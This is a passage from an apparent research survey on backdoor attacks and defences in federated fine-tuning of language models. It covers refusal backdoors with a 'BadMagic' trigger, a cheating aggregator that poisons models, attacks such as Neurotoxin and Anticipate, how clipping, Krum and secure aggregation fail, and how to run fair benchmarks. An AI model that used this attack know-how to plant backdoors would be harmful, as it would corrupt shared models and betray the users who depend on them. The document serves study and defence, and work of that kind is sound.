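*Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 16 nodes, each connected to three others. The experiments used Llama 2, with seven billion weights, and Qwen3, with eight billion, and the nodes held very different data. One attacker trained its adapter to refuse any request containing "BadMagic". After 24 rounds, the average attack success rate among its neighbours was 48% to 63%, depending on the model and data. In one setting, the backdoor hardly showed for the first twelve rounds and then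 spread quickly, so an early test could easily have missed it.

A node has access to only three other adapters, too few to tell which one is unusual. The CHORUS defence therefore tests what each adapter does.

The first test shows the model a few examples in the prompt, including one in which the model refuses a request containing an arbitrary word such as "Placid". The model is then given another request containing that word. A model with a refusal backdoor is much more likely than a clean model to copy the refusal, even though "Placid" isn't the real trigger. All the nodes that received the adapter share their scores and vote on whether to reject it.

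The second test looks for a refusal sentence that the adapter has memorised. The node collects sentences the adapter tends to produce and measures how much more likely each one becomes after appearing in the prompt. A clean model becomes much more likely to repeat the sentence, while a model that has memorised it was already likely to produce it and hardly changes. If $\Delta$ is the average increase in log-probability per token, the node calculates

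$$\frac{\Delta_{\text{received adapter}}}{\Delta_{\text{own adapter}}}$$

If seeing the sentence raises this measure by 2.0 for the node's own adapter but by only 0.1 for the received one, the ratio is 0.05 and the node rejects the received adapter. Common phrases such as "Here is the" hardly change either adapter, so the node ignores them.

In the setting where the researchers compared the two tests, each alone caught about 90% of the malicious adapters. Together, the tests caught every malicious adapter in every round and setting, and rejected at most 4.7% of honest ones. The average ASR among the attacker's neighbours fell to 2.2% or less, about the same as when the researchers removed the attacker's adapters by hand. With both tests, training took three to four times as long.

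These are the strongest results against a malicious participant of any defence described here, but they come from one preprint and mostly concern a single attacker. CHORUS also requires a majority of each node's neighbours to be honest, so a node with three neighbours can have at most one attacker among them. Both tests check only for refusals. A backdoor that makes the model praise a product would need a different test and might not involve any fixed sentence to recover.

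### What if the pretrained model already has a backdoor?

All of these defences look for something harmful in the clients' data or adapters. If the backdoor is already in the pretrained model, there may be nothing harmful in either. Every client can be honest and have clean data, but the final model will still contain the backdoor.

Freezing the weights makes a backdoor in them harder to remove. Honest training can't overwrite frozen weights and can only teach the adapter to counteract them, which is unlikely to happen if the trigger never appears in the clients' data. This follows from how the method works, but it would be useful to measure how often ordinary federated fine-tuning happens to disable such a backdoor.

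CHORUS would probably miss this backdoor too. Its second test uses the node's own adapter as a clean reference, but that adapter runs on the same pretrained model as the adapter being tested. The model would already be able to produce the refusal sentence with either adapter, so the node would treat the sentence as a harmless common phrase.

Clients can check that they have downloaded the published version of a model by comparing a digital fingerprint of the file. This shows that nobody altered the file on the way, but says nothing about whether the publisher is trustworthy. The same problem arises if the clients start from an adapter that someone has shared online. Lelle tested two ways to check such adapters:

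- Running the adapter on inputs with many different opening phrases caught 83% to 87% of the backdoored adapters without false alarms, even when none of the phrases resembled the trigger.
- A statistic calculated from the adapter's weights separated clean and backdoored adapters perfectly for the model with 1.5 billion weights, but did little better than chance for the one with seven billion.

The first check is therefore more useful, although Lelle developed it for a classifier with two possible answers. With open-ended text, a client would also have to decide which changes in the output are suspicious.

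The server could also add a backdoor, since it sends out the model in every round. *When the Aggregator Cheats* (2026) describes a server that reconstructs training text from a fifth of the clients' gradients and uses other language models to turn it into poisoned examples. In tests on Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 models with eight billion weights, the poisoned models did almost as well on normal questions as clean ones. A defence that runs on the server can't stop this attack, so the clients would have to test the model themselves.

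## What attacker and what server should an experiment assume?

An experiment on federated training for a phone keyboard should assume that attackers control well under 1% of the clients, and that the server picks clients at random and sees only the sum of their updates. When a few organisations fine-tune a model together, one malicious client may be a tenth of the total and take part in every round. Many published experiments mix features of these two settings, which can affect whether an attack appears to work.

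When Yoo and Kwak adapted the distributed backdoor attack to text, the backdoor kept fading during training. They note that the original experiments had attackers in every round or every second round, while theirs had an attacker in only one round in ten. The number of attackers also matters. In the Dim-Krum experiments by Zhang and colleagues, the average attack success rate (ASR) under Krum was 54% with one malicious client in ten and 96% with four.

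### What the main experiments assumed

| Experiment | Clients | Per round | Attackers | Rounds attacked | Schedule | Attacker controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bagdasaryan and colleagues, images | 100 | 10 | One client, or various shares | One, or repeatedly over 100 | Fixed | Whole update |
| The same, text | 83,293 | 100 | One client, or various shares | One, or repeatedly over 100 | Fixed | Whole update |
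| Sun and colleagues, images | 3,383 | 30 | 0.33% or 3.3% | Every tenth, or all | Fixed and random | Whole update |
| Yoo and Kwak, text classifiers | 100 | 10 | 0.1% to 1% in the main tests | Every 100th to every tenth | Fixed, but random in defence tests | Whole update |
| Zhang and colleagues, Neurotoxin | 1,000 to 8,000 | 10, or 100 in one test | One in each attacked round | 40 or more | Mostly fixed | Whole update |
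| Zhang and colleagues, Dim-Krum | 10 | 10 | 10% to 40% | All 30 | Fixed | Mostly data |
| Chen and colleagues, FedGraph | 10 | 10 | Up to 40% | All | Fixed | Data |

The schedule for the 2018 paper follows later descriptions by Sun and colleagues and by Yoo and Kwak.

A percentage of attackers can be measured against all clients, the clients in one round, or all the updates sent during training. In the Neurotoxin experiments, the attacker was one of ten clients in each attacked round, but Zhang and colleagues put the share at about 0.2% because the attacker sent only 40 of up to 22,000 updates. If those 40 rounds were consecutive, an attacker would need to control roughly 10% of all clients to expect one of them to be selected each round. With 0.2% of clients, it would expect a selection about once every 50 rounds, and the ordinary backdoor's accuracy in that experiment fell below 50% within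 11 rounds of the attacker leaving.

### How often does an attacker get a turn?

The expected gap between rounds that include a malicious client is about $1/(\epsilon m)$, where $\epsilon$ is the share of malicious clients and $m$ is the number of clients per round. The gap is 10 rounds with 1% malicious clients and $m = 10$, and also with 0.01% malicious clients and $m = 1{,}000$. In the second case, however, the attacker's update is averaged with 999 others instead of nine.

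This difference matters most when the server clips updates. If the limit is $M$, one attacker can move the average by at most $M/m$ in a round. Over $R$ rounds, attackers expect $\epsilon m R$ turns, so the most they can expect to move the model in total is

$$\epsilon m R \times \frac{M}{m} = \epsilon R M$$

The number of clients per round cancels out. Over 1,000 rounds with a limit of 1, attackers who make up 10% of the clients can push the model by up to 100, and attackers who make up 0.01% can push it by up to 0.1. The calculation leaves out honest training, which also weakens the backdoor between the attackers' turns. It still suggests that a lab that can't train 1,000 clients per round should use fewer clients per round and keep $\epsilon$ realistic, instead of putting one attacker in every group of ten.

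The gap is only an average. Suppose one client in 1,000 is malicious, the server picks ten per round, and training lasts 100 rounds. The attacker expects one turn, but the probability that it never gets one is

$$\left(1 - \frac{10}{1000}\right)^{100} = 0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$$

The attacker gets no turn in 37% of runs, exactly one in another 37%, two in 18%, and three or more in 8%. A fixed schedule would give it exactly one turn in every run.

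Fixed schedules hide variation even when attackers are more common. In Yoo and Kwak's experiment on newsgroup posts, the attacker joined about five of the 50 rounds. If the server had picked clients at random, the attacker would have joined two rounds or fewer in about 11% of runs and eight or more in about 12%. In 35% of runs, the attacker would have joined none of the last ten rounds, which matters a lot if the researchers report only the final ASR.

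The 2018 paper reports an average ASR of 50% over 100 rounds with eight attackers among 80,000 clients, but this result also depends on when the attackers are selected. By the formula, one of them should be selected about once every 100 rounds. Under random selection, even a perfect backdoor that never faded would average only about 37%, because it would be absent until an attacker was first selected. A 50% average therefore requires an early selection or a lucky sample of runs.

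A fixed schedule is fine for comparing two attacks. Yoo and Kwak chose one for their main comparison because the results varied less between runs, which makes differences between attacks easier to see. Sun and colleagues tried both a fixed schedule and random selection, and found the fixed schedule slightly more effective for the attacker. Estimating the danger to a real system, however, requires random selection and enough runs to show how much the results vary.

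### Can norm clipping and a little noise stop the attack?

In 2019, Sun and colleagues questioned whether backdoors were much of a threat under realistic conditions. They used EMNIST, a handwriting dataset, with about 100 digits from each of 3,383 writers. The attacker wanted the model to misread 7s as 1s only when they came from certain writers. Honest clients held correctly labelled examples.

The backdoor was much less effective when fewer than 1% of clients were malicious. It was also harder to plant when it targeted more writers, because the model had to learn more exceptions.

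Norm clipping, which limits the length of each client's update, stopped the backdoor at a limit of 3 with almost no loss of clean accuracy, even with an attacker in every round. In most rounds, 90% of honest updates had a length below 2, so the limit hardly affected honest clients. The attacker had to multiply its update by 30 for the backdoor to survive averaging, so it could change its own copy of the model by only 0.1 before scaling. A limit of 5 was too loose on its own, but adding noise helped. The amount of noise is unclear, because the paper's text gives 0.025 as the variance and a caption gives it as the standard deviation. If 0.025 is the variance, the standard deviation is about six times as large as the caption states.

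These experiments used only images. *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020) reproduced the set-up and added text. On EMNIST, a limit of 5 plus noise cut the ASR to 16%. On three Reddit tasks, a limit of 10 left it at 60% to 70%. On tweet sentiment, a limit of 15 cut it to 43%, and adding noise cut it to 35%. The limits differ, so the results don't cleanly compare text with images, but they are a good reason not to assume that a limit chosen for digits will protect a word predictor.

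Bagdasaryan and colleagues also tested clipping and noise on word prediction, in a round of 1,000 clients. The backdoor remained effective for some phrases when at least 50 of those clients (5%) were malicious. If 0.1% of all clients were malicious, the server would pick one malicious client for the round on average, and the chance of picking 50 would be practically zero.

*Attack of the Tails*, subtitled "Yes, You Really Can Backdoor Federated Learning", is the most direct answer to Sun and colleagues. It targets edge cases, inputs on which honest clients are less likely to correct the model. This weakens one of the protections in the 2019 experiment, but it doesn't increase the number of phones the attacker controls.

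### How many phones could an attacker control?

In *Back to the Drawing Board* (2021), Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and two co-authors at Google argued that research on poisoning had assumed far too many attackers. They noted that Gboard has about a billion installations, so an attacker with 25% of the clients would control 250 million Android devices.

They suggest that at most 0.1% of phones could realistically send updates based on poisoned data, and at most 0.01% could send updates that the attacker controls completely. The second number is lower because the attacker has to break into the phone's software. The attacker could buy phones for about $25 each, rent access to a network of hacked devices, or build such a network through a popular app, but would then have to avoid detection and keep the code working as the keyboard app changed. Anyone with the skills to do this could make money more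 easily by stealing passwords or committing bank fraud.

At $25 each, 0.01% of a billion phones would cost $2.5 million, before paying any engineers. The same percentage would cost much less in a smaller population. If a keyboard model for a less common language trained on 100,000 phones, 0.01% would be ten phones, or $250, and 1% would cost $25,000. The suggested limits are therefore reasonable for a very large population but could be too low for a small one.

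Shejwalkar and colleagues then tested attacks within these limits, but only untargeted ones, which try to make the model worse at everything. With plain averaging, poisoned data on 0.1% of clients lowered accuracy on handwritten characters from 83.4% to 81.4%. An attacker with complete control of 0.01% of clients lowered it to 73.4%. They describe plain averaging as highly robust, but most keyboard companies would surely notice a ten-point loss. Simple defences such as norm clipping kept the loss below one point in most settings, even with 1% malicious clients.

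Zhang and colleagues reply in the Neurotoxin paper that this work mainly concerns untargeted attacks. They are right that the accuracy results don't settle the question for backdoors, because a backdoor can leave clean accuracy almost unchanged. But an attacker needs the same resources to take over a phone whatever the attack is for.

The later attack papers don't really answer the argument about cost. Yoo and Kwak's lowest share of attackers, 0.1%, is ten times the suggested limit of 0.01% for complete control, though they acknowledge that the real share could be far smaller when more than 10,000 clients take part. In the largest Neurotoxin test, which had 100 clients per round, 150 of the 300,000 updates were malicious. That is 0.05%, or five times the limit. The 2018 paper's eight attackers among 80,000 are exactly at the limit, but that test had no norm clipping.

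An attacker with few phones would also know less about the model. Neurotoxin requires the attacker to know which weights changed most in the previous round. Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that only the selected phones receive the model being trained, and that the keyboard makes its suggestions with a different model. An attacker selected once every 100 rounds would usually see only one of the two consecutive versions it needs to compare. It could guess which weights changed most by using the change since it was last selected or by training on its own data, but experiments should test whether Neurotoxin still works with these guesses.

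### What can the server see?

In a simple version of secure aggregation, each pair of clients agrees on a secret random number. One client adds the number to its update, and the other subtracts it.

1. A and B agree on 50, A and C on 70, and B and C on 30.
2. A sends 1 + 50 + 70 = 121.
3. B sends 2 − 50 + 30 = −18.
4. C sends 10 − 70 − 30 = −90.
5. The server adds the three numbers and gets 13, which is also 1 + 2 + 10.

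The random numbers cancel, so the server learns the correct sum but can't detect that C's update was unusually large. Real protocols must also handle phones that disconnect halfway through.

This rules out Krum, Multi-Krum, the median, FLAME and Dim-Krum as originally described, but not the *BaFFLe* check or the ONION filter. Hiding the updates also makes norm clipping harder. Honest clients can clip their own updates, but an attacker who controls the software will skip that step. Sun and colleagues suggest range proofs, which let a client prove that a number is within a limit without revealing it. In 2019, they considered it an open problem to make these proofs efficient enough for federated learning. Bagdasaryan and colleagues also considered it an open problem to build detection of unusual updates into secure aggregation.

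A server could also divide the clients into groups, use secure aggregation within each group, and take the median of the group averages. With 100 clients in ten groups, a single attacker would affect only one group. But if 10% of the clients were malicious, about 65% of the groups would contain an attacker, and the median would offer little protection. Each group average also reveals more about its ten members than an average over all 100 clients would.

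Even without secure aggregation, Krum poses a privacy risk because it uses one client's update as the new shared model. Bagdasaryan and colleagues warn that others could partly reconstruct that client's data from the model. They also found that Krum can help an attacker when rounds are large. Among 1,000 clients, honest updates were so scattered that Krum was likely to select an update from one of a few attackers who stayed close to the current model. Krum's good results against rare words in the previous experiments came from rounds of only ten clients, so they may not carry over to a keyboard.

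Defences that compare updates can also reduce a model's accuracy when there is no attack. Bagdasaryan and colleagues' word predictor reached 19.3% accuracy with averaging and 16.2% with a median-based rule. On CIFAR-10, with 1,000 clients and non-IID data, Shejwalkar and colleagues measured 86.6% accuracy with averaging, 86.2% with Multi-Krum and 46.9% with Krum.

### What protects keyboards in practice?

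Shejwalkar and colleagues wrote in 2021 that real applications, such as Gboard and Apple's Siri, used only plain averaging to aggregate updates. In 2022, Zhang and colleagues wrote in the Neurotoxin paper that deployed systems did not try to detect malicious updates because they used secure aggregation. Google's 2023 paper on private federated learning in Gboard describes both secure aggregation and training with formal differential privacy.

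Formal differential privacy gives some protection against backdoors. In its simplest form, if training would produce a certain kind of model with probability $p_0$ without any attackers, then with $k$ attackers the probability is at most

$$p_k \le e^{kb}\,p_0$$

where $b$ is the privacy budget, and a smaller budget means stronger privacy. Suppose $b = 1$ and a clean run has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a model with the backdoor. One malicious phone can raise this to at most 2.7 in a million, and ten can raise it to 2.2%. With 14 phones, the limit is above 100% and guarantees nothing. Real systems often use more complicated definitions, but their guarantees also weaken as the number of attackers grows.

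The attack may still fail when the formal guarantee no longer applies, because clipping and noise continue to limit each update. But weak noise without a formal guarantee is a poor substitute for differential privacy. In the 2020 study of local and central differential privacy, a strict version in which every client adds noise to its own update reduced clean accuracy on EMNIST to 62%, while norm clipping at 3 or 5 left it at around 90%. A keyboard experiment should therefore use the same clipping limit, noise and number of clients per round as the system it is meant to represent.

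### Keyboards and organisations need different experiments

In cross-silo training, organisations such as banks or hospitals train a model together, and all of them take part in every round. Shejwalkar and colleagues give 2 to 100 clients as the practical range. In a group of ten organisations, a single attacker is already 10% of the clients, a share that would be implausibly high for phones.

Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that organizations acting as clients are unlikely to send manipulated updates, because contracts bind them and professionals maintain their software. Poisoned data is more plausible. They found data poisoning completely ineffective in this setting, even when the server used plain averaging, but they tested only untargeted attacks on classifiers. In the instruction-tuning experiments described earlier, poisoned data at a few of ten honest clients changed how a language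 model behaved.

| Assumption | Phone keyboard | Organisations fine-tuning a model |
|---|---|---|
| Clients | Thousands to billions | 2 to 100 |
| Clients per round | About 100 to 1,000, picked at random | All |
| Malicious clients | Up to 0.1% with poisoned data, up to 0.01% with full control; more if the population is small | At least one, so 10% in a group of ten |
| Main threat | Hacked phones | Poisoned data, including at honest clients |
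| What the server sees | The sum of the updates | Individual updates, if the organisations agree to it |

For organisations, the last row is a choice. They can let the server inspect their updates, which makes Krum, FedGraph and Dim-Krum possible. If they don't trust the server to see them, they need secure aggregation too and can't use these defences.

The common set-up with 100 clients and ten picked per round doesn't fit either case well. It has far too few clients for a keyboard, while 100 organisations would normally all take part in every round. It is still useful for comparing attacks with little compute, but the ASR it gives isn't an estimate of the risk to a real keyboard or a group of hospitals.

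## What does a fair test on a language model need?

A fair test needs attacks that have been shown to work on the model, the same conditions for images and text, and a measurement of how often the target output appears without a backdoor. It also needs several kinds of trigger, text from real users, properly tuned defences, enough repeated runs to show how much results vary, and a model people would actually use. The main benchmarks and code bases from 2025 and 2026 each meet only some of these requirements.

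### Attacks that work on the model

An image attack can fail on text because researchers adapted it badly. Yoo and Kwak adapted model replacement and the distributed backdoor attack (DBA) for DistilBERT, and neither worked well.

The server's momentum may explain the result for model replacement, because by the earlier calculation it eventually cancels the dilution from averaging. If the attacker also multiplies its update by ten, a weight that should go from 0.50 to 1.50 moves toward 10.50 instead, which could easily ruin both the main task and the backdoor. With this server, the attacker shouldn't scale its update at all. This explanation is a guess, because it assumes that Yoo and Kwak used the usual scaling factor for plain averaging, but it would be easy to test.

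DBA's failure probably has little to do with text. *BackFed* found that DBA also did badly on images when the attackers were selected at random. On CIFAR-10, its attack success rate (ASR) was 38%, compared with 58% for an ordinary patch with the same number of pixels. On the handwriting dataset FEMNIST, the rates were 0.2% and 65%. DBA was more successful and more durable when the attackers took part together, as in the original DBA study.

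Researchers should therefore repeat each attack on its original image task before adapting it, and then tune it on the text model without any defence. Every attack should get the same number of tuning runs. If an attack still fails with a malicious client in every round, the code or settings are probably wrong. The code for image attacks needs checking too. *BackFed* found that most attacks add the trigger after the image is preprocessed, although a real attacker can only change the original image.

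### The same conditions for images and text

Changing how attackers take part can reverse a conclusion about a defence. *BackFed* tested the same image patch on CIFAR-10 in two ways. In one, malicious clients made up 10% of the total and attacked whenever the server selected them. In the other, all of them attacked in a single round with scaled updates.

| Aggregation rule | ASR, repeated attacks | ASR, one scaled attack |
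|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 58.2% | 99.4% |
| Norm clipping | 48.9% | 0.0% |
| Trimmed mean | 82.6% | 0.8% |
| Krum | 5.1% | 75.8% |

Krum failed against the single attack because the scaled updates were close to one another, so it selected one of them. If a researcher had used the single attack for images and repeated attacks for text, Krum would have seemed to protect language models but not image classifiers.

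Image and text tests should use the same share of malicious clients, number of clients per round and share of poisoned examples. The share of poisoned examples differs even in *BackFed*, where attackers poisoned 20 of every 64 examples in the image tests but all of their examples in the text tests.

Limits on update size are harder to match, because a limit of 3 isn't equally strict for a digit classifier and a transformer. It is better to set each model's limit relative to its honest updates, for instance at the length that 90% of them stay below.

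The attack should also start when both models are equally close to convergence, because honest clients send small updates near the end of training, which helps the attacker. The server's learning rate also matters, because in *BackFed* a higher rate let attackers plant the backdoor faster but also let honest clients erase it faster once the attack stopped.

Wen, Geiping and colleagues (2022) came fairly close to a matched experiment in *Thinking Two Moves Ahead*. They tested Anticipate, in which the attacker simulates several future rounds, using its own data in place of other clients' data, and adjusts its update so that the backdoor still works after those rounds. They compared Anticipate with an ordinary attack on both image and text tasks, with norm clipping and ten clients per round. The table shows the ASR after the last attack, averaged over five runs.

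| Task | Clients | Attacked rounds in the first 500 | Trigger | Ordinary attack | Anticipate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, non-IID | 100 | 100 | Pixel pattern | 47.6% | 73.8% |
| Reddit, next word | 2,000 | 50 | Phrase about pasta | 11.0% | 31.3% |
| Sentiment140, tweets | 1,000 | 100 | Edge cases | 26.9% | 29.9% |

The two attacks in each row can be compared fairly because they faced the same conditions, but the rows can't be compared fairly with each other. The Reddit attacker had half as many turns, the triggers were of different kinds, and the attacker simulated nine steps ahead for images but only three for Reddit and two for tweets. Wen and colleagues chose the number of attacked rounds so that the ordinary attack would have some success. This is reasonable for comparing attacks, but it means the results don't show how much effort each task requires.

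They also ran a test in which the attacker took part in every round for a limited period. The paper's text and a figure caption give different lengths for this period on each task. For CIFAR-10, for example, the caption gives 100 rounds and the text gives 30.

Wen and colleagues' random schedule did help show whether Neurotoxin still works when the attacker has to guess which weights changed most. The attacker estimated these from its own clean data. Neurotoxin still made the backdoor last longer than the ordinary attack did, but the backdoor took longer to plant.

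### Several triggers and tasks

Testing a defence only against rare-word triggers can make it look much better than it is, as the results for Multi-Krum on GPT-2 showed. A test should include at least a rare word, an ordinary phrase or sentence, and a trigger without fixed words, such as a sentence structure or a paraphrase.

Researchers comparing attacks should also keep the number and position of trigger words the same. Yoo and Kwak found that adding more trigger words helped their federated attack even when centralised training had already reached 100%. The attack also worked better when the words came early in the text. An attack with three words at the beginning could therefore beat a better method that used one word in a random position.

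The test should include tasks where the model generates text as well as tasks where it assigns labels, since results for one may not hold for the other. If the attack's target is a behaviour, the researchers also need to check the judge for errors, as described earlier.

### Text divided by real users

*Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 50 papers on defences against poisoning and found that about half gave all clients similar data. Dividing text by label makes the clients' data differ, but it leaves out differences in vocabulary, which can determine how long a backdoor lasts.

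Suppose one person in a collection uses an unusual nickname 50 times and nobody else uses it. If we divide the text among 100 clients by author, one client has all 50 uses. If we spread the posts evenly at random instead, the expected share of clients with at least one use is

$$1 - 0.99^{50} \approx 0.39$$

Splitting the data by label has much the same effect if the nickname is unrelated to the labels. In the earlier formula for how an embedding recovers, $q$ rises from 0.01 to 0.39. If each client that uses the word moves its embedding halfway back, a backdoor stored in that embedding loses half its strength in about three rounds instead of about 138. A client that uses the word only once would probably move the embedding less, so the real difference would be smaller, but the label split could still make rare-word backdoors look much less durable than they are.

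Making a label split more uneven doesn't have a predictable effect either. In Yoo and Kwak's newsgroup experiment, the attack worked best when the clients differed most. Chen and colleagues' results mostly show the opposite, although they write that uneven data help the attacker. With plain averaging, the mean ASR was 73% when clients were very similar ($\alpha = 100$) and 56% when they were very different ($\alpha = 0.1$).

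Large collections of text by real users are available. Khan and colleagues trained a next-word predictor on posts from 342,477 Stack Overflow users, with 50 users per round for 1,500 rounds. But researchers have to decide how to handle users who write very little. *BackFed* drops Reddit users with fewer than 100 posts, which gives each client enough text to train on but leaves out most ordinary users.

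It also helps to report results for individual users. An average ASR of 50% could mean that the backdoor works half the time for every user, or every time for half of the users. Only 4% of the papers in the review by Khan and colleagues included such an evaluation.

### How often does the target appear without a backdoor?

A clean model's ordinary mistakes can inflate the ASR. To correct for this, let $b$ be the rate at which a clean model gives the target on triggered inputs, and $a$ the rate for the model with the backdoor. If the backdoor changes a fraction $g$ of the other answers to the target and leaves the rest alone, then

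$$a = b + (1 - b)\,g \qquad\text{so}\qquad g = \frac{a - b}{1 - b}$$

If a clean two-class model mislabels 10% of the inputs and the attack adds nothing, $a = b = 0.10$ and the corrected rate $g$ is zero. If the attack raises $a$ to 0.55, $g$ is 0.50. Researchers can also measure $g$ directly by testing only the triggered inputs on which the clean model doesn't give the target.

A fair test needs to try the trigger on a clean model, because the trigger alone can change the answer. *BackFed* tested IBA, an image attack that trains a second network to design the trigger. On CIFAR-10, the attack success rate was up to 60% before the attackers had poisoned anything. The model had no backdoor at that point, and the triggered images were adversarial examples.

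A second check is to run the backdoored model on inputs without the trigger, which shows whether the attack has changed the model's behaviour in general. Chen and colleagues report these rates, and the results below are for one rare-word attack on Llama 2 with plain averaging. The last column gives the result of the same formula, with the rate without the trigger as $b$.

| Attacker's goal | With trigger | Without trigger | Corrected rate |
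|---|---|---|---|
| Insult the user | 71% | 0% | 71% |
| Give the wrong sentiment label | 73% | 51% | 45% |
| Answer harmful requests | 48% | 44% | 7% |

The attack on sentiment labels looked slightly stronger than the insult attack, but the trigger accounted for much less of its success.

Wen and colleagues' results on tweets may have a similar problem. Their two attack methods averaged 27% and 30% success on Sentiment140 after the last attack. *BackFed* trained a clean model on the same collection, and that model misclassified 27% of ordinary tweets. The models and test tweets were different, so the error rates may differ too, but without a clean baseline for Wen and colleagues' model, it is hard to know whether much of either backdoor was left.

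### Defences tuned to a stated loss of accuracy

A fair test needs to check that the model still works after a defence is applied, because a defence can stop a backdoor by ruining the model. When Chen and colleagues tried strict differential privacy, the attack success rate (ASR) of all five attacks fell to zero, but the model also began to produce nonsense.

Researchers should decide how far a defence may lower clean accuracy, tune every defence to stay within that limit, and then compare attack success rates. *BackFed*'s results for FEMNIST show how much the limit matters. Robust learning rate (RLR) is a defence that reverses the change to a weight when too few clients agree on its direction.

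| Aggregation rule | Clean accuracy | ASR, pixel patch |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 74.8% | 65.2% |
| Norm clipping | 73.3% | 66.9% |
| Krum | 68.2% | 0.2% |
| Median | 54.1% | 26.4% |
| RLR | 27.9% | 0.2% |

If a defence may lower main-task performance by at most two percentage points, norm clipping is the only one of the four that qualifies, and it doesn't stop the attack. If the limit is seven points, Krum is clearly the best. Ranking by ASR alone would put RLR level with Krum, even though RLR makes the model almost useless. Better settings could change these figures, so the defences have to be tuned before they are compared.

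The attacker should also know which defence the server uses. Khan and colleagues found that about 40% of the papers they reviewed relied on simple attacks, such as swapping labels or sending random numbers. They recommend testing each defence against attacks designed for it.

Wen and colleagues found that Krum, Multi-Krum and the median worked well against Anticipate. But they had designed Anticipate to get past norm clipping, so this result doesn't show how those defences would do against an attacker who had prepared for them. FedGraph looks for groups of similar updates, so an obvious test would be to give each malicious client different examples and penalise it whenever its update becomes too similar to the others'.

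### Durability, repeated runs and intervals

Backdoors with similar ASRs at the end of an attack can differ greatly in how long they last. In *BackFed*'s CIFAR-10 tests with a pixel patch, the ASR at that point was 58% with plain averaging and 60% with the median. After the attackers left, the ASR stayed above 50% for 263 rounds with plain averaging but only six with the median. The tests stopped after 300 rounds, so a reported lifespan of 299 rounds means only that the backdoor lasted at least that long.

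A backdoor can more easily stay above a fixed ASR threshold of 50% when the clean model often outputs the target anyway. If a clean text classifier outputs the target 20% of the time, an ASR of 50% is a corrected rate of 37.5%. For an image classifier with a clean rate of 1%, the same ASR is a corrected rate of 49.5%. Holding both classifiers to a corrected rate of 50% means raising the text classifier's ASR threshold to 60%.

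Results also need confidence intervals, because training runs can vary a lot. In one newsgroup setting, Yoo and Kwak report an average ASR of 86.9% over five runs, with a standard error of 4.3 points. The usual 95% interval for five runs extends 2.78 standard errors either side of the average, which here is from about 75% to 99%.

The number of test inputs adds further uncertainty. Many of the percentages that Chen and colleagues report look like counts out of roughly 100 prompts. If so, and treating the two tests as independent, the four-point difference between 48% and 44% has a margin of error of about 14 points. More prompts would reduce this margin but wouldn't show how much the result changes when the researchers retrain the model.

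### A model that people would use

Results on an outdated model may depend on features that current systems lack, such as embeddings that the clients train. The right model depends on the use. A small next-word predictor is still sensible for a keyboard, while a test for organisations should use a recent open model with adapters. The published result should state the exact version, the adapter's rank, which matrices the clients train and how the server combines them.

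Llama 2 is useful for comparison with earlier work but shouldn't be the only model tested, because results can differ between models. Chen and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5 and Mistral. With plain averaging, one attack that made the model insult the user succeeded 81% of the time on Llama 2, 38% on Mistral and 18% on Qwen2.5.

### A worked example with invented numbers

The numbers in this example are invented. A lab wants to know whether a sentiment classifier is easier to attack than a ten-class image classifier. In its first experiment, the attack succeeds 84% of the time on text and 58% on images, so text looks far more vulnerable.

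The lab then notices two differences in the set-up. Malicious clients made up 2% of the text clients but only 1% of the image clients. With ten clients per round over 100 rounds, the expected number of times a malicious client was selected was therefore 20 on text and ten on images. The text model had also finished training before the attack, while the image model was still improving quickly. The lab corrects these differences one at a time, and then corrects for how often a clean model already gives the attacker's target output, which is 1% for images and 20% for text.

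| Step | Images | Text | Text minus images |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 58% | 84% | +26 points |
| Malicious clients reduced to 1% for text | 58% | 68% | +10 points |
| Both models converged before the attack | 70% | 68% | −2 points |
| Corrected for the clean rate | 70% | 60% | −10 points |

The formula above gives the values in the last row, which are $(0.68 - 0.20)/0.80 = 0.60$ for text and $(0.70 - 0.01)/0.99 \approx 0.70$ for images. These values reverse the original difference.

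These figures are averages over five runs. In each run, the server selected attackers at random, but the lab used the same attack schedule for images and text. The corrected rates follow.

| Run | Attacker's turns | Images | Text | Images minus text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 72% | 66% | 6 points |
| 2 | 8 | 65% | 49% | 16 points |
| 3 | 14 | 78% | 71% | 7 points |
| 4 | 7 | 61% | 52% | 9 points |
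| 5 | 10 | 74% | 62% | 12 points |

If the lab ignores the pairing and treats these as ten separate runs, the 95% interval for the difference is about −2 to 22 points. The result could then be due to chance. But both attacks tended to do better when the attacker had more turns, and comparing runs with the same schedule removes much of this variation. The standard deviation of the five differences is 4.1 points, so the interval is

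$$10 \pm 2.78 \times \frac{4.1}{\sqrt{5}} \approx 10 \pm 5$$

The lab can now be fairly confident that images were easier to attack in this set-up. Without shared schedules, it would have needed about 20 runs for each kind of data to get an interval this narrow.

This still compares only one image task with one text task. Another trigger or a next-word predictor could give a different answer.

### Which benchmarks come close?

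The table compares four set-ups from 2025 and 2026.

| Source | Data | Clients' text | Clean or untriggered rate | Durability | Largest language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *BackFed* | Images and text | Divided by real users | Noted for one image attack | Measured | Under 20 million weights |
| Kim and colleagues | Text | Not divided by real users for film reviews | Assumes 50% for one attack | No lifespans | GPT-2 Medium, 355 million |
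| Zhao and colleagues | Text | Similar for all clients | Not measured | Not measured | Llama 2 and Vicuna, 7 billion |
| Chen and colleagues | Text | Divided artificially | Measured without the trigger | Not measured | Three models of about 7 billion |

*BackFed* is the best starting point for comparing image and text tasks because it includes both, along with 14 attacks and 17 defences. But its text experiments cover only model replacement, and its tables of defence results cover only images. Its attackers also don't know how the server combines updates, so it doesn't test the defences against an attacker who has prepared for them.

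*SoK* (2025) is another benchmark. Its code, FLPoison, covers backdoors and other kinds of poisoning. *BackFed* trains clients in parallel and reports that this made it more than seven times as fast as FLPoison on CIFAR-10 with 100 clients per round.

Kim and colleagues have published their code, which would help in adding GPT-2 and BERT. For larger models, Zhao and colleagues have a useful test of poisoned data at honest clients, and Chen and colleagues cover the widest range of attacker goals. None of the four gives intervals with its main results.

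A practical next step would be to add a model with adapters to *BackFed*, run the same attacks and defences on the benchmark's image and text tasks, and test a clean model with every trigger. This would take less work than building a new benchmark and would keep the image results comparable with earlier ones.

### What can a smaller test still show?

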